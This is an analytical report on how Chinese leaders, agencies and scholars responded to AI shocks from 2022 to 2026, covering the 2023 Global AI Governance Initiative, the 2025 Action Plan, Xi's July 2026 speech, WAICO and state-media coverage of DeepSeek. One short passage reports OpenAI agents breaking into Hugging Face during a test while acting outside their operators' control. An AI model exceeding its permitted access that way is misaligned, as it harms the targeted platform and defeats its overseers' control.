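# How the Chinese government and Chinese experts have responded to AI shocks

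## Who speaks for China on AI, and the events they were answering

China and the United States lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and since late 2022 the Chinese government has had to react to a series of sudden AI events, most of them American. Since then, Chinese leaders have called for worldwide rules on AI and pressed Chinese companies to catch up with their American rivals. Outside observers disagree about how these two policies fit together. They disagree partly about evidence, because foreign reports can present a speech by President Xi Jinping, a newspaper column or a professor's interview as what "China" thinks, although these sources carry very different weight.

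An *AI shock* is a sudden event (a model release, an incident, a cut-off of technology) that makes governments revise their view of what AI can do or who leads. Shocks sometimes force governments to make rules. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a newsletter article on the 2026 talks, notes that the Cuban Missile Crisis helped bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty and that the Chernobyl disaster led to international reporting of nuclear accidents. All of the article's examples ended in rules, so they are little evidence of how often shocks have that result. A shock can also set off *racing*, putting speed and relative position in AI ahead of caution for fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead.

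*Global AI governance* means the rules, standards and institutions for AI that states agree among themselves. In Chinese usage, it also includes developing countries' access to the technology. In his remarks on governance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for helping countries of the Global South build their own AI capacity, according to Global Times' *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security", according to Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). A Chinese call for "AI safety" may therefore concern censorship or hacking as much as systems that escape human control.

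Analysts interpret Chinese policy in three competing ways. The first is that Beijing wants shared rules. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo of Chinese statements from MIRI, a US institute that favours international limits on advanced AI, traces China's willingness to engage back to at least 2017. The second is that Beijing is competing. Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, describes two countries vying for control of AI with both civilian and military uses. The third is that Beijing is doing both. LeidenAsiaCentre (2025) finds that China's international AI policy reflects an ambition to shape rules that suit its own technology and a worry about isolation.

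Leaders of the Chinese Communist Party announce decisions in set phrases called *tifa* (提法), which officials repeat to show loyalty. Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the research organisation RAND, observes that leaders use many of these phrases to resolve a conflict between two priorities by telling officials to pursue both. One example is "integrated approach to development and security". A Chinese document that promises both fast AI growth and safe AI therefore uses a standard formula, and it is evidence that the government is pursuing both only if the government's conduct also shows this.

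### Whose words carry weight

The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) quotes Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, as saying that the authority of an official comment depends on "the place of the issuer in the institutional hierarchy." Documents that the leadership approves collectively rank highest, including Party Congress reports, five-year plans and the communiqués of the Central Committee, the Party's governing body between congresses. According to Wang, the drafters of a Party Congress report receive several thousand suggested revisions over a year. Debate happens earlier, in an internal (*neibu*) system of papers with limited circulation. The public sees the outcome, but outsiders rarely learn whose views were rejected.

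Xi's own statements set limits that no ministry will openly cross, but they seldom settle details. In 2018, for example, he said that China must ensure AI is "safe [or secure], reliable, and controllable", and officials had to work out what that required. Sheehan found no sign that, up to 2023, Xi had intervened in the AI rules as he had in matters he managed personally, such as the crackdown on private tutoring and the cancelled share offering of the payments company Ant Group. Xi's statements are therefore much better evidence of the goals officials must appear to pursue than of the rules that will follow.

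Below Xi, no single member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost leadership, holds the whole AI portfolio. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 guide to the two countries' AI agencies, describes this division of responsibility as a deliberate balance. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits above the internet regulator, while Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees economic planning and the science programme. Premier Li Qiang heads the State Council, China's cabinet, which issues the major development plans, including the 2025 "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy. When he speaks on AI, he speaks for the whole government. Sheehan stresses in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that real power nonetheless lies with the Party, even inside state ministries.

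Three agencies come up repeatedly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and has written most of the binding AI rules, including those on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots. It also runs the compulsory registration and testing of models before release. For years its main concern was politically unwelcome content. Sheehan reports that over roughly the past two years, the CAC and the bodies under it have widened their focus to include AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and loss of human control. CAC regulations are among the strongest evidence of the government's position because companies have to comply with them.

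After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently gave the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planner, the job of coordinating AI policy across ministries. It did not announce this, and Sheehan could not confirm how the arrangement works. Since mid-2023 the NDRC has been listed second among the signatories of key regulations. An agency responsible for economic growth now has a say in the rules, which matters when judging how much a safety statement from another ministry will influence policy.

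The foreign ministry is the most visible of the three and the least able to carry out what it promises. It speaks for China at international meetings, but Asia Society concludes that it lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the CAC, the NDRC or the security services. Its statements therefore show China's diplomatic position but are poor evidence of domestic priorities. Melanie Hart, formerly of the State Department, told reporters that Beijing used talks under President Biden mainly to gather information and often sent diplomats without AI expertise, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*. That may be right, but it is one side's account. Sheehan lists the CAC, the NDRC and the science and industry ministries as also part of the Chinese delegation to the first official AI talks, held in Geneva in May 2024. And a foreign ministry with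 little technical staff would send generalists whatever its intentions.

In the press, editorials in *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Committee, carry the most authority, followed by articles signed "commentator". Both reflect views that the Central Committee has approved. Xinhua, the state news agency, carries leaders' speeches and news of government decisions. Experts disagree about how authoritative columns under collective pen names are. Wang treats the *People's Daily* foreign-affairs column "Zhong Sheng" as authoritative, if often alarmist. The China Project reports that the China scholar Michael Swaine later judged such columns to be at best a prominent kind of non-authoritative comment. It seems safer to treat them as informed opinion until a leader or a ministry says the same thing.

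*Global Times* causes the most confusion abroad. It belongs to *People's Daily* but is a commercial paper, and Miller holds that nothing in it is authoritative "in any meaningful sense". Foreign outlets have nevertheless based headlines about Chinese intentions on its editorials, including one in 2016 that urged plans to take Taiwan by force. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss does find early commentary of this kind informative, as a sign of domestic pressure that the government is choosing to permit. The paper's page on Xi's July 2026 speech is authoritative, but only because it is a Xinhua report of a speech by Xi.

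### What a scholar's view shows

Scholars in China are closer to policymaking than their lack of government office suggests. Xue Lan, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. The computer scientist Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, helped convene the network of institutions that China presented in 2025 as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Asia Society notes that neither man has the authority to negotiate. They influence policy through what Sheehan calls a "policy funnel". A change in the world creates a problem, and the outlook of Xi and the Party defines what kind of problem it is. Scholars, companies and journalists then argue over remedies, and the bureaucracy writes the rule. Ideas can move back and forth between these stages.

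The 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms is a good example of the funnel. It began as an attempt to control online news, but ended up including protections for workers after academics and journalists documented how delivery apps' algorithms pushed couriers into dangerous working conditions. Sheehan thinks there was unusual room for such debate on AI because the questions were technical and new, and ministries had not yet committed to positions. Rivalry with the United States is a much more sensitive subject, so scholars may well have less room to debate it.

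Chinese experts who publish a view on AI at least think it is worth saying and safe to say. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that experts have considerable freedom where the leadership has not set a position, so what they choose to say gives some indication of what they believe. It also gives a reason to doubt that their warnings are a show for foreigners, since many come from speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. Some experts may still be repeating a message they were told to give, or may want to be seen as far-sighted by the rest of the world. Their warnings also don't reliably predict spending. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, but his own academy has not been a major producer of safety research.

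Collections of quotations need to be read with particular care. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) searched for Chinese and American statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and found them in both countries. Their work shows that senior Chinese scientists voice concern, but because they searched for such statements, it doesn't show how many disagree. They also say that it gives no insight into private discussions among policymakers. MIRI's memo has the same limitations.

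Publication in a Party newspaper gives a scholar's view only limited extra authority. At the end of July 2026, *People's Daily*, the Party's main paper, published an interview in which Xue Lan discussed the risks of AI and China's responsibility in governing it. Pekingnology, a newsletter on China, presented the interview to English readers. The editors of *People's Daily* evidently found his argument acceptable, but it is still the view of one influential man, and on Wang's scale it ranks well below an editorial. Scholars can also win government support without changing national priorities. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) regarded government backing for the safety network as a significant victory for those who had long warned of catastrophe, but judged that the leaders' immediate priority was innovation for growth.

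### The five shocks

The five events that Chinese officials and scholars were responding to differ in origin and in what they revealed. Some showed a *capability*, meaning what AI can do or who can build it. Others exposed a *vulnerability* in a country's supplies or computer networks. A few pointed to a *danger*, meaning AI that acts outside its operators' control or makes serious harm easy to cause. Only DeepSeek-R1 came from China, and it showed a capability. Comparing it with ChatGPT is therefore a fair way to compare responses to a domestic shock and a foreign one, but there is no Chinese incident to compare with the American ones that showed a danger.

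Dates can also mislead. The CAC and two ministries completed China's rules on synthetic media on 25 November 2022, after years of preparation and five days before ChatGPT came out. Had they finished slightly later, the rules would have looked like a response to it. After 2022, China needed economic growth and was also alarmed by the American lead that ChatGPT had revealed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), in a history of Chinese AI policy, attributes the loosening of controls in this period to the need for growth, while Sheehan gives more weight to the alarm.

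The first shock was the US chip export controls, which exposed China's dependence on foreign suppliers. On 7 October 2022 the Department of Commerce restricted China's ability to buy or make certain advanced chips, citing their military uses in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the rules blocked the chips needed for the most advanced AI, the software and machinery for making such chips, and the components for building that machinery. An update in October 2023 closed loopholes, but other routes stayed open, including licensed sales, computing power rented from third parties and open-source technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. In December 2025 President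 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, in return for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The chatbot ran on a large language model, a system that learns to produce text from huge quantities of it, and showed a mass public how suddenly the technology had improved. It arrived less than two months after the chip controls. DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a study of Chinese AI developers, calls the two events "dual shocks" because developers saw how far ahead the Americans were just as Washington cut off the best hardware for catching up.

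In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American systems and whose trained parameters anyone could download, run and modify. This shock came from a Chinese advance in AI capability. Williams writes that narratives of American leadership "collapsed" as a result. That may be fair about the narratives, but the American lead shrank and did not disappear. Estimates that Geopolitechs gathered in May 2026 still put Chinese models about seven or eight months behind.

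Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Many of those flaws had no fix yet, so Anthropic gave access only to its own researchers, a few partners and vetted security specialists. The shock came from abroad and showed at once a new capability, the vulnerability of networks everywhere, and the danger of misuse. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy in the Biden White House, concluded that greater AI capability also makes both countries more vulnerable, which would mean that winning the race would not make either side safe.

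Three months later, in July 2026, OpenAI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The break-in came from abroad and exposed weak defences, but it posed a different danger from the earlier shocks because the agents acted outside their operators' control.

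## The government's case for global governance

China's leaders set out their general position on advanced AI in October 2023, a year after the first American chip controls and eleven months after ChatGPT's release. Their argument has changed little since. They say AI creates dangers that cross borders, so no country can manage them alone. They also say it creates wealth, and that countries without it will fall further behind. If a few rich states write the rules, they argue, those states will protect their own lead, so every state should have a say, preferably through the United Nations. In their view, countries also need access to computing power, data and trained people to profit from AI or regulate it.

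The argument has support outside China. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

### The 2023 Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued that day, presented it as proposals on development, security and governance. Five days later, China's ambassador to the UN sent the text to Guterres, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative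 of China* (2023).

Much of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, concerns what states owe one another. It says that countries supplying AI products abroad should respect the buyer's sovereignty and obey its laws, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's "social systems". The wording is broad enough to appeal both to small states worried about foreign propaganda and to governments that don't want foreign chatbots to discuss their politics.

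On safety, China asked developers to make AI more predictable and easier to explain, to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace, and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It also proposed testing and managing AI according to its level of risk. China had therefore called for human control well before Xi spoke publicly about losing it.

The Initiative's sharpest language concerns access. China opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It named no country, but the complaint closely fits the American chip controls. Washington tightened those controls in the same month, but Chinese officials had probably drafted the Initiative before then, so the original 2022 controls are the likelier target. The Initiative does not respond to ChatGPT as directly as it does to the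 chip controls.

Chinese developers have since added a safety argument to this complaint. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of reports for the Asia Society (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), relays the view of several Chinese contacts that American limits on computing power make AI less safe, because laboratories short of chips have less computing power for testing. The argument is plausible, though the same contacts also want the limits lifted for commercial reasons. The Initiative also does little to address the military worries behind the limits. On military AI, China asked only that all countries, especially major ones, adopt a "prudent and responsible attitude".

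The most ambitious part is the last sentence, in which China supported discussions at the UN about an "international institution to govern AI" but did not propose one. The text also asked for decisions by consensus and "a gradual approach", and under those rules any reluctant state could delay the others.

### The 2025 Action Plan and Li Qiang's proposal

Over the next two years China worked mainly on the part of this programme that concerned developing countries. Xi (2026) listed the results in his WAIC speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*. They included a resolution on "capacity building" (helping countries acquire the skills and equipment for AI), which the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus.

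The next general policy statement was the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), released at WAIC on 26 July 2025. Its 13 points can be grouped by purpose as follows.

| Purpose | Points | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Access and infrastructure | 1–7, 9, 12 | Data centres, computing power and clean energy; shared data; open-source communities; AI in industry and public services; training and joint laboratories for developing countries |
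| Standards | 8 | More dialogue among national standards bodies; a role for the international ones |
| Safety | 10 | Risk assessment and testing; sharing information on threats; emergency response; research on interpretability; ways to trace misuse |
| UN processes | 11 | Carrying out the UN's Global Digital Compact; support for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI |
| Dialogue beyond governments | 13 | Exchanges among companies, researchers and think tanks |

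Nine of the 13 points are about building AI and spreading its use. Only point 10 is devoted to safety, though other points include proposals for safety guidelines for open-source communities and regular safety checks on AI in public services. Point 10 is still much more specific than anything in the 2023 text. It covers emergency response and the sharing of threat information, which officials in different countries could organise.

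None of the points commits anyone to do so. The usual verbs are "we need to", "we encourage" and "we support", and no point includes a deadline or a sum of money. Point 11 comes closest to an obligation, since it calls on states to honour commitments they had already made in UN agreements. It also backed a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, but that was a UN process and China was one of many supporters.

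It is also unclear whose plan it was. *World AI Conference Recap* (2025), by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, notes that the plan came out under the conference's name and not directly from the central government, and that nobody identified a government body to carry it out. Concordia AI still took the safety provisions as strong support for international measures. That seems generous when it is unclear who is responsible for the plan, although the foreign ministry published it and no ministry has disowned it.

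*China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), points out that the White House had released its own AI Action Plan a few days before China's. The timing was convenient for Beijing because it invited a contrast between an American plan and a plan for everybody. But it is weak evidence that the American plan provoked the Chinese one. A 13-point text for a long-scheduled conference can hardly have been written in a few days, and much of it develops the 2023 Initiative.

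Premier Li Qiang opened the conference. The government published only a summary of his speech, in which he acknowledged public concern about AI's risks, called for wider agreement on how to balance development with safety, and said that humans should always control AI. Concordia AI, whose staff attended, found the messages very similar to those in his 2024 speech and reported that he discussed some topics in more depth than the summary suggests.

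Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, according to CGTN's *Chinese Premier Li Qiang calls on countries to coordinate AI governance* (2025). State media said its goals were cooperation on innovation, closing the gap between countries with and without AI, and coordinated governance. At a meeting with more than 30 countries and international organisations, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu invited governments to help design it. The proposal had no timetable, but the organisation existed within a year.

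### Xi in Shanghai, July 2026

Xi attended WAIC in person for the first time on 17 July 2026 (Vaid 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). He made four recommendations, on openness, safety, respect for different civilisations, and global governance. On safety, he asked countries to take AI's "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) seriously and to set up systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Near the end, he called for constantly improving measures to "forestall loss of control" (失控).

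Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, knows of no earlier time that Xi mentioned loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She thinks "inherent" risks may refer to flaws in the design of models, which would bring him closer to the many Western researchers who worry that a system could pursue aims its makers never intended. Her caution is justified, because an essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before suggested a broader idea of human control that includes preserving people's own judgement and power.

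People who attended the conference disagreed about how much official thinking had changed. In the reports by Alvin Wang Graylin and colleagues, Paul Triolo calls Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that they "could have been written by me". Graylin concluded from conversations that same week that Chinese regulators still care mostly about information security and political content, and that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to win much support from them. Both may be right, since officials still have to work out what Xi's phrase requires, as they did with "controllable" AI after 2018.

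In his passage on safety, directly after asking for human control, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above another's. This restated Beijing's 2023 complaint about American restrictions. The complaint has become harder to make, because Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in the same month that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on their own advanced models.

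Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches or mention it in passing, she writes, but Xi had also given it more substance at a science conference a few days earlier. She attributes the shift to Chinese models having nearly caught up. While the models lagged, officials regarded the dangers of the most advanced systems as remote. Now, in her view, officials need to show that they share other countries' concerns if they want to lead.

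That explanation fits the dates better than the idea that Xi was reacting to Mythos, the American model that alarmed governments in April. He had already warned of loss of control in January, at a closed Politburo session on future technologies, so his concern did not begin with Mythos, though the model may help explain why he raised it in public.

The promises in the speech were all about development. Over five years China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses, set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and bring a weather-warning system called MAZU to 30 countries. These are the first figures in any of the main texts since 2023, and they are modest, with the courses averaging 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world. Xi gave no figure, institution or date for the measures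 against loss of control.

The government released two documents alongside the speech. One is a development cooperation plan issued by the NDRC, China's economic planner, and other departments. It covers eight areas, including data, computing power, open-source development and training, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). This partly addresses Concordia AI's complaint about the 2025 plan, since a powerful ministry has now endorsed the work on access.

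The second document, from the internet regulator, is an initiative on the global governance of AI agents. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, notes that it has a section on "respecting diverse governance models", which echoes the sovereignty clause of 2023. Agents were a main theme of the conference. Speakers at its smaller sessions discussed whether agents should have legal status and which technical standards should apply when agents from different countries interact. The conference also produced an action plan on AI ethics, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

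Between 2023 and 2026, safety became more prominent in Chinese leaders' statements, while the funding and the named institutions were mainly for development.

### WAICO's members and powers

The organisation Li proposed is now the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Guterres present, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Fudan University (2026) reported that seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first member to ratify, and WAICO had 38 founding members by then, according to a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026)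 ("Global AI governance depends on action").

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a briefing from a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists 37 members of WAICO. Sixteen are in Asia (the list counts Russia there), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Kenya have joined. The United States, Japan and every member of the European Union are missing. So are India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Their absence is awkward for a body that claims to answer the call of the Global South, since all three have large AI ambitions.

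Under the charter, as SESEC describes it, a Council of members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Any state may join, and the Council can admit observers and create working groups. The organisation's three priorities are capacity building, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, says the main functions include harmonising technical standards and making systems from different suppliers work together. The agreement also mentions safe and trustworthy AI as an aim. None of these accounts mentions a power to inspect a laboratory, restrict a model or penalise a member.

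The institution China raised in 2023 was meant to govern AI and was under discussion at the UN. WAICO instead exists to promote cooperation and operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026). Guterres still called it a "natural development" of the Initiative. A government that wants quick results has good reason to prefer a willing group of 38 to a negotiation among more than 190. But China objected in 2023 to rules made in small groups, and WAICO can avoid that objection only by staying open to everyone and leaving rule-making to the UN.

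### Who gains from WAICO

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's forum, is sceptical of WAICO. She sees it as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance, a counterweight to Western-led bodies, and a way to move the Global South onto China's "AI stack", the chips, models and software that AI services run on. Her argument depends on standards making it expensive for a country to change supplier once it has trained its engineers on Chinese systems and built its data centres to Chinese specifications, even if nobody forces it to stay. The Israeli security institute INSS (2026) sees WAICO as part of China's established pattern of creating international institutions under its own leadership.

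Commercial success and diplomacy support each other. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a powerful model, just before the conference, and Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's bid to lead on governance would attract little support without models of that quality. Schaefer is unsure that the bid will work. Earlier Chinese attempts to found technology-governance bodies have had little success. She finds this offer more attractive than most, but wants to see a broader range of countries sign up first.

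Costigan replies that China's audience is the countries that have no frontier laboratory, not Washington. China is offering them protection from exclusion, and they are a group that, as she remarks, "covers most of the world". Their governments may have to choose between Chinese technology on easy terms and very little technology at all. There is independent evidence that such governments want what WAICO promises. The UN dialogue in Geneva drew more than 1,500 submissions, and Graylin and colleagues report that most non-governmental groups ranked safety first while governments ranked capacity building first. Guterres has proposed a UN fund for skills, data and affordable computing, which would serve much the same purpose as WAICO.

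Graylin concludes that the sceptics are right about China's intent and the defenders are right about the substance of the programme. This is persuasive up to a point, since Kenya or Laos could be better off as members even if Schaefer is right about Beijing's motives. Whether they also come to rely on China will depend on practical details, such as whose models the training courses use and whether the matching service is open to suppliers from outside China. Costigan doubts that Beijing would put respect for other cultures before its own politics. For example, she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the language model that Taiwan is building, on its own data and in traditional Chinese characters, to reduce its reliance on Chinese technology.

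### Limits and verification

In 2025, more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state signed a call for the UN to set binding thresholds for AI development. China's main texts set no such thresholds. The 2023 Initiative proposes testing by risk level, but it does not specify who would do the testing or at what level a developer must stop. The closest thing to verification in the Action Plan is a suggestion, listed under help for developing countries, that leading countries build platforms for recognising one another's safety assessments. In 2026, Xi spoke of a bottom line for security (安全底线) without saying where it is. None of the three texts limits the size or capability of a model, requires governments to report accidents, or lets one country check another's claims.

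Some of this is normal for diplomatic texts meant to win wide agreement. Verification also conflicts with China's calls since 2023 for respect for sovereignty and for "differences in policies and practices among countries", because inspectors would have to enter laboratories and look at models, chips and records. A limit on the most advanced models could also make the slight American lead over China permanent.

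Some Chinese experts and officials may be willing to go further than the documents do. Several people Graylin met in Shanghai told him, without prompting, that they supported an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He called this the most concrete opening for multilateral cooperation he came across. These were conversations at a conference, and the proposal does not appear in the Initiative, the Action Plan or Xi's speech.

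## DeepSeek and the case that Beijing is racing

Chinese officials had spent two years reacting to American advances and restrictions when, in January 2025, the release of a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, shocked American investors. Nvidia's share price fell sharply on 27 January, apparently because investors thought cheaper models would need fewer of its chips. A government that believed it was in a race had good reason to celebrate this success and then speed up, so what Chinese leaders and state media did next is useful evidence of whether Beijing believed it was racing.

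### How state media presented DeepSeek

In *Narrating DeepSeek to the Self and the Other*, Lupano (2025) searched the *People's Daily* website for articles from two months in early 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, and found 27 commentaries in the Chinese edition and 15 articles in the Italian edition. She used software to identify unusually frequent terms, then read the texts closely. She does not count how many articles made each argument, so her study shows what the newspaper argued but not how often. The examples from other outlets below are a selection.

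The Chinese commentaries said surprisingly little about DeepSeek itself. Only one, from 6 February, discussed the technical advance and the people behind it. Most treated the company as one of Hangzhou's "six little dragons", a group of young technology firms, or as an example of what private business could do for the nation. The Italian edition was more boastful, reporting on 31 January that DeepSeek had shaken the "invincibility" of the American technology industry. Lupano concludes that official media are more measured at home than abroad. But the comparison is uneven because her Chinese texts are all commentaries, while her Italian ones include news reports, which had a stock-market fall to describe. Officials boasted on Chinese platforms too. The analysis firm Graphika found diplomats, embassies and state media using Weibo and Toutiao, as well as X and Facebook, to promote DeepSeek as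 a challenge to American dominance, according to Business Recorder's *Chinese state-linked accounts hyped DeepSeek AI launch ahead of US stock rout*.

Several outlets presented R1 as proof that the American chip controls had failed. Asia Business Daily's *Humble about 'DeepSeek' Success in China?* reports that *Global Times* did so on 28 January, quoting a telecommunications analyst, and called for cooperation between the two countries in the same coverage. On 18 February, a commentary on the *People's Daily* website said the little dragons had shown that China could break through "high walls" on its own. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said at his annual press conference on 7 March that "small yard, high fence" policies could not hold back innovative thinking. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had been less confident in a 2024 interview, saying that his company's problem was the ban on advanced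 chips, not a lack of money.

The commentators credited the nation for home-grown talent. On 19 February, one described young engineers debugging models on the subway and sketching designs at breakfast stalls. Liang hardly appears in the articles Lupano collected, although foreign reporters wrote about him at length. By 18 March, a commentator was crediting the Communist Party with finding the "key" to innovation.

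The coverage presented DeepSeek's decision to publish R1's weights, the trained parameters, as a gift from China to the world. The commentary of 18 February called the little dragons' technologies "public goods" and praised "technological equality" (技术平权). Another, on 26 February, denied that China was competing for "global scientific and technological dominance". This is as direct a denial of racing as the coverage contains, but it could have been printed whether or not China was racing, and the same article said that China was on its way to becoming a "strong country" (强国) in science and technology. The decision to publish the weights was also the company's own, and it won DeepSeek users all over the world.

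Foreign governments soon began to restrict DeepSeek's app, citing data security. In early February, after Australia and South Korea had limited its use by officials, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China opposed stretching the concept of national security and had never told companies to collect data illegally. State media were blunter about criticism of Chinese technology in general. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, observed in March that *Global Times*, *People's Daily* and Xinhua portrayed such criticism as jealousy.

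### What the government did next

On 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out, Liang attended a meeting where Premier Li Qiang took comments on his draft annual report to the legislature. Officials must have invited him before the model attracted attention abroad, so they had already noticed his company. On 17 February he attended Xi's meeting with the heads of leading private companies in the Great Hall of the People. Jack Ma was there too, more than four years after regulators had halted his company Ant Group's share offering. Lupano describes the meeting as a new bargain, in which technology companies would get more public support and serve the Party's national project in return.

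The government supervised the industry as well as supporting it. *The Wall Street Journal* reported at the end of February that the Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal China's progress in AI, or that the Americans would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The report relied on unnamed sources and described advice rather than a formal ban. Still, the advice is what you would expect from a government worried about losing secrets to a rival.

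At a Politburo study session on AI on 25 April 2025, Xi told members to face up to the gap with the leading countries and redouble their efforts. He called for self-reliance in high-end chips and basic software, and for a "whole-nation system", the Party's term for concentrating state resources on a strategic goal. He also warned that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for laws, as well as systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Party routinely pairs calls for development with warnings about risk. This warning had some effect, since emergency response appeared in the Global AI Governance Action Plan three months later, but the industrial goals had far more money and institutional support.

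Xi also said at that session that Chinese AI should be strongly oriented towards applications. The State Council turned this into targets in August 2025 with its "AI Plus" plan, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Under the plan, AI agents and the newest smart devices should reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The plan sets no target for reaching a given level of machine intelligence, or for reaching it first. It was not a reaction to DeepSeek, because Li had announced the AI Plus programme in March 2024.

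### Kimi K3 and open models

China had another such success in July 2026, when Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 to coincide with WAIC. DigiChina's editors, in a forum on the conference, call the timing "seemingly coordinated". It may have been, but any company would want to launch a model while the world's technology press was there. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America found Moonshot's booth rather bare, and an employee told her that this was "the next DeepSeek moment". She writes that the model set off a firestorm in Washington.

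Xi reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI in his speech at the conference, though there had been reason to doubt it. Kendra Schaefer explains in the same forum that the largest models cost so much to train that companies are tempted to keep them closed and charge for them. More powerful models are also more dangerous to release, and a company cannot recall the weights once it has published them. She thinks Beijing is continuing anyway because popular open models can make other countries dependent on Chinese technology while cheap American alternatives are scarce. She also expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

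Releasing open weights suits a contest for users better than a race to be first, because American laboratories can study whatever Chinese companies publish. But a country some months behind gives away less by publishing than the leader would, so Beijing may abandon openness if China catches up. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting transfers of advanced technology abroad. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, companies replied that tighter controls could slow innovation and drive away foreign users.

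### The draft export controls of October 2026

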